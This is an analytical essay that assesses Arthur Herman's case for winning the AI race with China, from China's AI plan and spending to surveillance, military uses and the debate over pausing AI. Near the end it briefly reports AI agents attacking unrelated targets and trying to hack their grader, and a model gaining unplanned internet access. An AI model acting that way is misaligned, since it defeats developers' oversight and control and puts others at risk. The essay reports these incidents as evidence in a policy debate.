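# Arthur Herman's case that the United States must win the AI race with China

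## Who Arthur Herman is and how he reads China's 2017 AI plan

Arthur Herman is an American historian who also writes on defence and technology policy. Since 2017 he has argued in newspapers and magazines that China is pursuing artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing to gain global dominance, and that the United States must stay ahead. His argument relies most on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

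Herman has a doctorate in history and classics from Johns Hopkins University and has written ten books. *Gandhi and Churchill* was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. *Freedom's Forge*, on how American business produced victory in the Second World War, is the closest to his later writing on technology, which often uses wartime mobilisation as a model. He was a senior fellow for years at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, where he directed the Quantum Alliance Initiative. Its *Arthur Herman* page now lists him as a former fellow. He is a senior research fellow at the Civitas Institute in Texas.

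Herman's main texts on AI and China begin in August 2018 with National Review's *The High-Tech War With China*. A Forbes column, *China's Brave New World Of AI*, covers similar ground. He then wrote a sequel in National Review in 2021, an essay in Tablet in 2023, a long essay in Commentary in 2024, and another National Review article in 2025. The 2021 and 2024 pieces also appeared on the Hudson Institute's site. His Wall Street Journal op-ed is about quantum computing. He most recently wrote about AI in *Founder's Fire* (2026), a book mostly about American entrepreneurs. Henry Olsen reviewed it for the Washington Free Beacon in *America's Vision Statement*. He took the book's conclusion to be that Donald Trump should enthusiastically support the AI revolution, and counted Herman among the "AI fans" who want to beat China for national-defence reasons.

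Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. China has a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. The plan serves a bid for global dominance. In the Commentary essay Herman writes that "all of China's AI research and development is aimed at one goal", which is hegemony.
3. A Chinese lead would endanger American security and liberal societies, through surveillance and new weapons.
4. Slowing down would hand China that lead, and fear of a machine takeover is no reason to do it.
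5. So the United States needs a national strategy to win.

The first premise is documented, and the second is an inference about motive. Herman supports both with an account of the plan's origin, a sum of money, a forecast and a description of how China organises the work, all of which can be checked.

### The AlphaGo story

Herman begins with AlphaGo, a go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind division. In March 2016 it beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and more than 280 million people in China watched. On 25 May 2017 it defeated the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, who tried every style of play he could think of. The Chinese authorities had banned live coverage, which Herman attributes to fear of national humiliation. In Herman's telling, China's leaders then saw "the future not as something to fear but something to seize", and less than two months later they released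 their AI plan.

The dates are right. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists, the State Council completed the text on 8 July and released it on 20 July, 44 and 56 days after the game. But six weeks is very little time to write a national programme with industry targets thirteen years out, and the Chinese government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, a year before Ke Jie lost. That plan is available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The 2017 plan lists it among the foundations China already had.

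The provinces had started planning even earlier. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count of 20 AI plans from 14 provinces in 2015 and 2016. Guangdong published its plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets".

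So the Ke Jie match did not set off China's AI effort, though it may well have helped push an existing effort up the national agenda. Herman's Forbes column makes roughly that smaller claim, saying that the match got Beijing's attention and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, saw what AI could do on a battlefield. The difference matters for the second premise because a plan prompted by a national shock looks like a strategic response to a rival, while one that gathered up several years of provincial industrial policy looks more like economics, at least in its beginnings.

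### What the State Council wrote

Herman reports the plan's headline goal accurately. The State Council wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and it set three steps toward that goal.

| Target year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
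| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, some fields world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Much in DigiChina's translation also supports reading the plan as a move against rivals. The opening pages describe AI as a new focus of international competition and call on China to build a first-mover advantage. The plan's goal for 2030 includes "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". A separate section covers military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian organisations and the armed forces.

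The plan gives less support to Herman's claim that it had "one goal". The State Council gave at least as much space to growth, factories, medicine, an ageing population and the environment as to that goal. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, was behind in high-end chips, and had a supply of top talent "far from meeting demand". It also asked for ethical rules and safety supervision, with international cooperation on both.

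None of this disproves Herman's second premise, since a government that wanted hegemony would be unlikely to say so in a public notice. Other sources offer better evidence of motive. Xi Jinping, in a speech that Zeng quotes, called AI an "important strategic handhold" in global competition over science and technology. Gregory Allen, writing for the think tank CNAS (2019), concluded that Xi and the rest of the leadership consider being at the forefront of AI critical to future military and economic power. This evidence establishes that China's leaders see themselves as competing with other countries over AI, but not that they are single-mindedly seeking world domination. For that claim, Herman offers his own reading of the Chinese Communist Party.

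### The $150 billion

Herman cites $150 billion more often than any other number, but his description of it changes. In National Review in 2018, he called it a "national goal of spending" by 2030. In the 2021 sequel, he called it "total investments". By 2024, in Commentary, he was describing it as money already available, writing that Xi "has set aside $150 billion in government funding", some of it for police surveillance.

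The likeliest source is the bottom row of the table. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In July 2017 a dollar bought about 6.8 yuan:

1,000 billion yuan ÷ 6.8 yuan per dollar ≈ $147 billion

Matt Sheehan did the same conversion in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) and got $160 billion, because the yuan had risen by then. RADII's *AI Builds Up in China, Divides US Tech Titans* refers to headlines that "China wants to build a $150 billion AI industry", which read the figure correctly. It describes how big the companies should become and is not a budget. The State Council gave no total in the plan's section on funding. It called for a mix of public money, bank finance and private capital, "dominated by the market".

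*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the most careful early attempt to estimate what the Chinese state spent on AI. Acharya and Arnold took the finance ministry's totals for 2018 and estimated AI's share from grant records and calls for proposals. They put it at 1 to 3 per cent of the 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 3 to 10 per cent of the 371.8 billion yuan for applied research and development. With a very rough allowance for military research, they estimated a total of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion for the year. They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, but they were fairly confident that spending was below tens of billions a year. On what they called very generous assumptions, state-backed venture funds might have added another $2 billion to $8 billion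 of investment in AI businesses.

Allen gave a higher figure in the CNAS report, where he put central and local spending on the plan and a related industrial plan, Made in China 2025, "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". The two estimates may not conflict, because Allen counted all spending over an unstated period and CSET counted research spending in one year. $150 billion is not an absurd guess at what the state might spend in the long run. Spread over 2018 to 2030, it comes to about $11.5 billion a year, which is above the CSET range for research but feasible if the venture funds are included. Herman mistakenly presented a target for industry as a sum the government had committed.

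Herman's figure is now out of date. Bank of America forecast that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with the government supplying as much as 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion), according to Fintech News Hong Kong. That government spending would equal more than a third of Herman's total in a single year. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* also lists three rounds of a separate national semiconductor fund, worth roughly $98 billion together.

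The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) reported a bigger figure in June 2026, two trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years for a national network of computing hubs. This figure can be misread in the same way as the old one. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had floated the number in January 2025 as a projection of total investment. Trivium's analysts were also unimpressed by the amount, which is around $60 billion a year, against the $760 billion that the big American cloud companies were set to spend in 2026. Herman was right that Beijing would put serious money into AI, but he did not foresee that American companies would outspend it by this much.

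### The 33 per cent forecast

A second number in the Commentary essay is wrong. Citing the market research firm IDC, Herman writes that China's spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) will reach 33 per cent of the world's AI investment by 2027, up from 4.6 per cent in 2022, and will probably total $13 billion.

The 33 per cent in Herman's sentence must be generative AI's share of China's own AI spending, not China's share of world AI investment. His sentence almost exactly follows the wording of *China's GenAI sector investment surges, projected to reach $13 billion by 2027* (2024), a report on IDC's forecast in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article puts China's generative AI spending in 2027 at $13 billion, about a third of the just over $40 billion forecast for all Chinese AI spending. It also gives IDC's forecast of $512 billion for world AI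 spending, of which $13 billion is 2.5 per cent. For $13 billion to be a third of world investment, the total would have to be about $39 billion.

The article's growth rates confirm this. Chinese generative AI investment grows by 86.2 per cent a year from 2022 and reaches $13 billion after five years, so it starts at about $0.58 billion. Total Chinese AI spending grows by 25.6 per cent a year, which puts it at about $12.8 billion in 2022. The first figure is 4.5 per cent of the second, which matches Herman's 4.6 per cent allowing for rounding.

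IDC's other forecasts contradict the larger claim. *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (IDC, 2022) put China's share of global AI investment in 2026 at 8.9 per cent. Sun (2023), in *China's investment in AI expected to reach $38.1b in 2027* for China Daily, reported a later IDC forecast of 9 per cent for 2027. The newspaper made the error, which overstates China's share thirteenfold, but Herman used it as evidence that China was ramping up "on a historic scale".

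### Who carries out the plan

Herman describes China's AI work as "centralized and regimented and entirely focused on a larger agenda", and contrasts it with an American industry scattered across more than 67,000 companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe this top-down portrayal as familiar, and Zeng quotes a report for the US Congress in which "most analysts" saw a unified, whole-of-government effort that gave China an advantage.

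Sheehan reads the plan differently in MacroPolo. He contrasts it with China's high-speed railways, where central officials planned the lines and state-owned companies built them, for about $360 billion in a decade. For AI, he argues, the State Council wrote a "wish list". In English, it has 530 words on strategic objectives and 6,704 on tasks, which range from maritime robots to smart fisheries, with little on how anyone should achieve them. Local officials then pick items they can deliver, because a visible AI project may help them win promotion. A police branch in Beijing paid 2.75 million yuan for person-tracking software, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste. He also named areas where Beijing does give orders, chiefly AI chips and military projects.

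Zeng goes further. All 14 provinces with early AI plans issued new ones after July 2017, and he thinks many of these were the old plans relabelled to attract central government money. He believes foreigners mistook a scramble for funds, among officials with little interest in geopolitics, for a coordinated national effort. His account of the provinces is persuasive, but his claim that geopolitical factors are "largely irrelevant" is less so, given Xi's own words and the state's pursuit of domestic chips.

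Beijing has also tightened its control since Sheehan and Zeng wrote. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the technology analyst Dan Wang describes AI companies that still remember the 2020 regulatory crackdown on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and face official pressure to buy Chinese chips when they would prefer Nvidia's. Yet the local scramble continues. The German research institute MERICS finds "cash-strapped local governments" joining the current campaign to spread AI through the economy, while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

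A loosely run effort can still succeed. According to Global Times, China's industry ministry put the AI industry's 2023 output at 580 billion yuan. If the ministry was counting the same companies, that was already well past the 400 billion that the State Council wanted from the core industry by 2025. Sheehan thought the method would suit economic goals like this better than scientific breakthroughs. But the loose organisation weakens Herman's inference from how the effort is organised to what it is for. If mayors and company founders are mostly chasing promotion and profit, we can infer little from their combined activity about whether China has a single aim.

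### Who leads in late 2026

In 2021 Herman warned in National Review that America's lead in advanced technology "may be passing permanently to China". Much of his evidence came from outside AI: a Chinese quantum computer, 5G networks and patent filings. On AI he cited the $150 billion, a warning from a US national commission under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and a count of AI companies, though that count favoured the United States, which had more than 2,000 to China's 1,189. Three years later, in Commentary, he called the United States "currently the global leader in AI technology".

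The United States is still ahead. Wang estimates that it leads China by six to nine months in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. He says it also has about seven times as much compute as China, meaning the processing capacity needed to train and run those models, and that this gap is widening.

Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run, and some of his reasons still stand. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, while America has added about 200, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction where the United States has none. But China is held back by a shortage of advanced chips, and Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He attributes the shortage to American export controls, so Herman could fairly reply that America kept its lead partly because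 Washington acted to protect it. But analysts at Recorded Future judge that the controls almost certainly prompted Beijing to speed up funding for its own chip industry.

Even so, Chinese labs have stayed close. Their engineers are trying to make up for the chip shortage with better algorithms and chip fabrication. Wang writes that for a while they also remained not far behind through distillation, training one model on the output of another. A lead of six to nine months is short enough to lose, so Herman had reason to worry in 2021. But five years later, the permanent loss he feared has not happened. The United States is still ahead, and its lead in compute is growing.

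## The danger he sees in a Chinese lead

Herman fears a Chinese lead because of what the Chinese state already does with AI. He makes his case most fully in the 2024 Commentary essay. He argues that AI strengthens one-party rule in China and gives China's military better weapons and faster decisions, and that China sells its surveillance tools to other autocracies. He concludes that a Chinese lead would spread an illiberal order, and he calls the treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, "just the first bitter sip" of what Beijing has in store for everyone else. He also speculates about AI and biological weapons.

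### Policing in Xinjiang

Herman's argument is strongest on Xinjiang. He describes face and iris scanners at checkpoints, 160,000 cameras in the regional capital, Urumqi, and an app that flags people for police to investigate.

His source for the app is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The app connects officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that pools data on everyone in the region. The researchers could read the app's source code and recreate many of its screens. They had no password and did not connect to the servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box".

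Officials use the app to record details as small as the colour of a person's car. The system then looks for anything irregular, such as high electricity use, or a driver buying petrol for a car registered to someone else. It treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch counted 36 types of people the police single out for data collection, including those who have stopped using smartphones. Officials investigate the people the system flags and send some of them to political education camps. One man set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release from detention, and the police told him to stay away from public places.

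All this supports Herman's claim about repression, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Much of the system seemed to run on simple "if this, then investigate" rules, and Human Rights Watch could not tell how far it used more advanced algorithms. The app did include facial recognition to check faces against identity photographs. The system also needed enormous human labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households. Better AI could do more of this work with fewer people, which is a good reason to worry, but China built the system without leading the world in AI.

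Herman also writes that the app's alerts feed "directly" into an AI system that supervises China's judges, a link that his source, Human Rights Watch, does not support. The group did not know whether the platform was connected even to other surveillance systems in China. It described something closer to a way around the courts, in which police hold people indefinitely, and without lawyers, for things that are not crimes under Chinese law.

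### Whether AI reduces unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence that AI itself helps the party. Herman quotes David Yang of Harvard, one of the four economists who wrote it. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with records from nearly three million government contracts, and found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, which suggests that the policing mattered, not just local wealth.

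The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, some of it for ordinary commercial customers, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. So spending on repression can fund innovation, which supports Herman's picture of a state and an industry that strengthen each other. But the economists say explicitly that they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI, or its AI innovation mainly from repression. Their view is very different from Herman's claim that all Chinese AI research has one goal.

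### The social credit score

Herman is much less reliable on social credit, which he describes as "scoring ordinary people and rewarding them for their fidelity to the rules". In Forbes, he imagines an airline turning away a passenger because of past treatment for alcohol abuse, unpaid parking tickets or visits to the wrong websites, and says this is "now a daily reality" in China.

Most specialists on China's social credit system disagree. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, Daum (2021), a senior fellow at Yale Law School's China centre, examined two draft directories from the State Council's General Office, one listing the data the system uses and the other the penalties that can result. He concluded that social credit was mostly a bureaucratic interface for existing laws. According to an account of his views in Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature,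 not a Bug!'*, the score itself is the most persistent myth, and the legislation mainly covers companies and relies on records such as permits and penalties. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) also reports that there was no unified national score, and that facial recognition and AI were not part of the data.

Herman's version has some basis. The government's 2014 outline called for a national system by 2020, and *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) cites reports of a pilot in the city of Rongcheng with rewards and punishments. Chinese courts also blacklist people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts, and can keep them off flights and high-speed trains. Herman is right about this penalty, which he mentions in the Commentary essay, but a court blacklist is very different from an algorithm that grades everybody's behaviour.

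Herman's argument would lose very little without the social credit score. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee calls it "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks people should worry about more invasive surveillance, in China and elsewhere. The Xinjiang platform is one example, and it is worse than the score Herman describes.

### What the PLA wants from AI

For the military step Herman relies on Koichiro Takagi, a fellow at the Hudson Institute. Takagi (2022), in *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, drew on papers by senior PLA officials and strategists and found four main uses:

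- unmanned weapons, including swarms of drones;
- processing large amounts of data, for example from undersea sensors around China;
- faster military decisions;
- cognitive warfare, which means influencing how opponents think so that they lose the will to fight.

According to Takagi, American strategists also commonly discuss the first three. Only the interest in cognitive warfare is distinctively Chinese, and Herman himself advises scepticism about it. Takagi has since played it down further, writing in War on the Rocks that PLA writers discuss it mainly as mass persuasion and that practical uses such as unmanned weapons dominate. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles from the army's newspaper and found that their writers also worry about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation.

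Herman leaves out Takagi's view that in 2022 the PLA was behind American forces in both mechanisation and information systems, and that US restrictions on chips would be a major blow to it. But Takagi also argued that a military that is behind overall might catch up by using AI well in a few places, which Herman could have used to support his case. Takagi's example is the German army, which defeated France in 42 days in 1940 although only a small part of it was mechanised.

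The PLA clearly wants AI and is working to get it, but the claim that AI would give it a decisive advantage is a forecast. The United States is already using AI in combat on a large scale. The reporter Katrina Manson told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. American forces were using it in a campaign against Iran that had hit about 12,000 targets by April 2026.

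### Who controls the companies

Herman thinks military-civil fusion gives China an advantage here. He writes that under Chinese law, anything private companies develop in AI "automatically belongs" to the PLA. He makes this claim in a parenthesis within his summary of Takagi, whose 2022 article does not contain it.

The claim that the PLA owns everything is legally wrong. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, a sweeping duty that does not transfer ownership. The National Defence Law lets the state requisition property, with compensation, when it mobilises for defence. It also gives the state ownership of technology developed with its defence spending. That rule would be unnecessary if the PLA already owned everything.

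In practice Chinese agencies buy AI, and the contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied record these purchases. Herman's own example is Hikvision, a camera maker whose products the PLA uses. Joint laboratories between universities and the armed forces would also be unnecessary if the army owned the results anyway.

Herman gave a softer version in an interview with NTD, where he said companies' work belongs to the government and the military "if they need that capability". This is closer to the truth, because a Chinese company that refused the state would have little protection. Beraja and colleagues point out that even the most successful entrepreneurs cannot count on their property rights, and mention the months Jack Ma spent in detention. The state can probably get what it wants from a company if it pushes hard enough, but using that power gives founders less reason to build anything,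 because they fear expropriation.

American companies, by contrast, have to be "coaxed, not coerced". Herman says that Google employees, for example, refused to work on facial recognition for identifying terrorists. He seems to mean Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System. Google's part was to analyse drone video and build a map-like display, and it did leave after its workers protested. The Pentagon then turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Coaxing eventually worked on Google, which dropped its objections to working on weapons in 2025.

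The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is a harder case for both sides of Herman's contrast. *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) describes how Anthropic wanted to rule out certain military uses of its models, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. When they could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and looked for other suppliers. Dees concludes, as Herman does, that private firms have an effective veto over American defence. Anthropic's refusal supports them. But the government punished the company for refusing, which is hard to call coaxing, and according to Manson the armed forces were still using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the Iran campaign, so they did not go without AI.

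Herman told NTD that companies' freedom to refuse is a "handicap" in the race. That freedom is also one of the liberal principles he wants the United States to protect by winning.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Herman's third step also relies on Yang, who told an interviewer that exports of Chinese technology "could generate a spreading of similar autocratic regimes". The research behind this is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which identified 1,636 deals in facial recognition and related surveillance technology announced from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China came first with 250 deals and the United States second with 215.

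Those totals hardly justify Herman's phrase "huge amounts", since China's share is about 15 per cent. The economists' stronger findings come from checking whether each pair of countries traded any surveillance AI, and whether they traded other advanced goods, such as robots. Relative to other exporters, China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI than those other goods. Its sales of surveillance AI also tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 points, while American sales showed almost no tilt.

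The averages for the world's 100 largest economies show how modest the raw difference is:

| Surveillance AI deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies buy more overall, but China is unusual in selling more to countries that are not strong democracies. However, the economists had to rely on deals that companies chose to announce, and they knew the value of only about 5 per cent of them.

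The most worrying finding is that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. There was no sign of a rise beforehand, and they did not buy more of China's other advanced goods. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, which the economists measured mainly by how elections were run.

This is good evidence that governments under pressure turn to China for these tools, but it doesn't establish that the tools made them more autocratic. A ruler determined to keep power may both buy cameras and rig an election, and would have rigged it without the cameras. An effect abroad is plausible, since police AI did reduce unrest in China. But mature democracies that bought Chinese systems did not become more autocratic, so any effect depends heavily on the buyer. In an earlier abstract, the economists say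 only that "to the extent that" China is exporting its surveillance state, this can produce more autocracies.

### Could AI weaken the party instead?

Cameron Berg, who directs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, thinks Herman's first step is backwards. In an April 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*, Berg argues that language models learn to weigh evidence and follow an argument by training on human writing. A chatbot is also harder to censor than a website, because it holds millions of private conversations that follow each user's questions. Beijing seems nervous, since it lets companies train on a source only if 96 per cent of the content is safe by the official standard. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that officials fear chatbots could lead people to question the party.

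Berg's evidence is less encouraging than his conclusion. He describes Chinese chatbots that criticised the party or the economy, but the companies withdrew them, in one case within 72 hours. The team that stripped the censorship out of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek was European. He also cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Princeton in which a Chinese model called the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese weapons scientist, an answer that leaves a user who believes it worse off than a blocked page would.

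Berg thinks censorship will also hold Chinese models back overall. Yet the same study found that the gap with Western models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that most of the damage is limited to the topics the censors target. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of China's public debate about AI to "control, not consent". Berg's argument also does not apply to the surveillance that Herman describes, because facial recognition does not involve conversation. The party has contained chatbots so far, though they may still cause it trouble.

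Another objection is that liberal states can misuse these tools too. The American company Thermo Fisher supplied DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police before announcing in 2019 that it would stop. Manson mentions new protests in the United States over the use of AI in immigration enforcement. Human Rights Watch accepts that surveillance can erode democracies, but adds that courts, privacy laws and a free press help to expose and check it. That supports Herman's preference for an American lead, provided those checks keep working, and he would have to protect them if the race put them under strain.

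### From repression at home to dominance abroad

Repression at home is the best supported of Herman's four steps. Trade data also support the claim that China sells the tools of repression to governments likely to misuse them. The evidence shows what the PLA wants from AI, but much less about what it would gain. The last step, in which Beijing remakes the world on its own terms, is an inference.

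Besides the exports, Herman offers two pieces of evidence that China wants to govern other societies as it governs Xinjiang. One is that China has the money and technology to remake the world, which the Soviet Union never had. The other is China's work in international standards bodies, where documents leaked in 2019 showed it shaping the rules for facial recognition. Both concern China's means and influence and do not establish that intention. The party's fear of unrest at home is enough to explain why it built the surveillance system. Foreign governments that buy the cameras mostly want to stay in power. They may end up dependent on Chinese suppliers, and Beijing might exploit that, but Herman does not show it happening.

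It is also unclear how much of the danger depends on who leads. China built the Xinjiang platform and became the largest exporter of surveillance AI while the United States was ahead in AI overall. A better American model would not have prevented either. Human Rights Watch recommended sanctions on the officials responsible and controls on exports to them, and Washington could adopt both measures whether or not the United States led. Herman's argument for staying ahead is stronger on the military side, where relative capability matters directly.

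## Why he opposes pausing or regulating AI

A country can stay ahead only if it keeps building, so Herman needs an answer to people who want to slow down. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate AI. Herman rejected both ideas in his Tablet essay of that year, *How to Win the AI War*, largely because he thinks there are things the technology can never do.

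### The argument of the Tablet essay

Herman starts with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following handwritten rules. The data can be sounds, images, words or financial transactions, as long as a computer can represent them as arrays of numbers, called tensors. If A and B have gone together in the past, the software predicts that they will again, and more data improves its predictions. Herman thinks this is powerful enough to imitate Churchill's prose or help defeat an enemy in battle.

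Herman bases his view of AI's limits on Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Larson argues that analysing data does not lead to knowledge of cause and effect, so machine learning "can never supply real understanding". A program may mimic thought well enough to fool an observer, but Herman concludes that its inferiority to humans in thinking, imagining and creating "remains permanent".

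He therefore dismisses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "Rise of the Machines fantasy" left over from the Terminator films. But he defines AGI as a scenario in which AI applications become so powerful that they decide to replace humanity. The term usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, whatever its motives. Herman thus rejects the claim that AI could become this capable together with the separate claim that it would decide to replace humanity.

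Herman opposes regulation because of who would gain from it. He thinks Altman could use his influence to get rules that favour OpenAI, and that officials could use public fear to control an industry that few members of Congress understand. He thinks those officials would stifle local innovation and enlarge the state, as in China. He also argues that "No calls for an international moratorium will slow down Beijing's work on AI". He admits that AI has unknown risks and worries about deepfakes, but his remedy is to speed up work on tools to counter them.

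In his 2024 Commentary essay, Herman quotes Sultan Meghji, a Duke University professor, who said that a pause would "absolutely" give China an advantage. He also calls hopes for international limits "illusory". He cites Eric Schmidt's warning that a six-month pause would only benefit Beijing, but rejects the proposal Schmidt made with Henry Kissinger for limits on both countries. Schmidt's two positions are compatible, because the limits would bind China too, while the pause would bind only America.

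### What AI could do by 2026

The idea of a permanent ceiling on machine reasoning has not held up. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. The release included a formal version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers.

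A new construction is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will always be inferior at imagining and creating. Herman could still rely on Larson's narrower point, since a proof requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the physical world, or say that the system proved the conjecture without understanding it. But how dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, whether or not it understands. AlphaGo, in Herman's own telling, seemed to anticipate Ke Jie's every move. His case also depends on AI being powerful enough to determine which country shapes the world, which fits badly with his confidence that it is too limited to get out of hand.

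Mathematical ability is not evidence that people will lose control of AI, meaning that developers cannot correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. An incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he says similar, milder incidents have happened there too. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

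After a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains these models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI could still stop its models and fix the problem, so it had not fully lost control of them. But real AI systems, not only those in films, have now done things their developers did not want. Nobody yet knows whether developers will keep control of much more capable systems, and Herman's argument about pattern recognition doesn't settle the question.

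His argument about jobs is stronger. He dismisses forecasts that AI could displace 300 million jobs (Goldman Sachs) or 85 million by 2025 (the World Economic Forum) because, he says, they ignore the jobs AI creates. The Forum did count those jobs and expected 97 million of them, which supports his conclusion. Employment has not collapsed since, though the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Herman's reassurance also depends on people making the decisions after AI has laid out the options, which is less true of agents because they act on their own.

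### Pausing and pacing

Amodei agrees with Herman on many points. He thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build it first. His company, Anthropic, also says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

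But he also wants democracies to slow down. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he is worried that AI has begun to help build its successors, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong, so he thinks extra time would now be well spent. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has already begun this.
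2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. The United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Amodei would not let the United States fall behind. He says, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Unless export controls widen the lead, the United States can't gain that much time on its own, and Amodei needs the agreement with Beijing that Herman considers illusory.

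Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has more room to slow down than Herman suggests. Writing for Forethought, a research organisation, he says that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute can replace researchers and allow more experiments at once, so a country with more chips can also move faster. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips and American companies do not. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is among those who share Herman's view that any slowdown would help Beijing.

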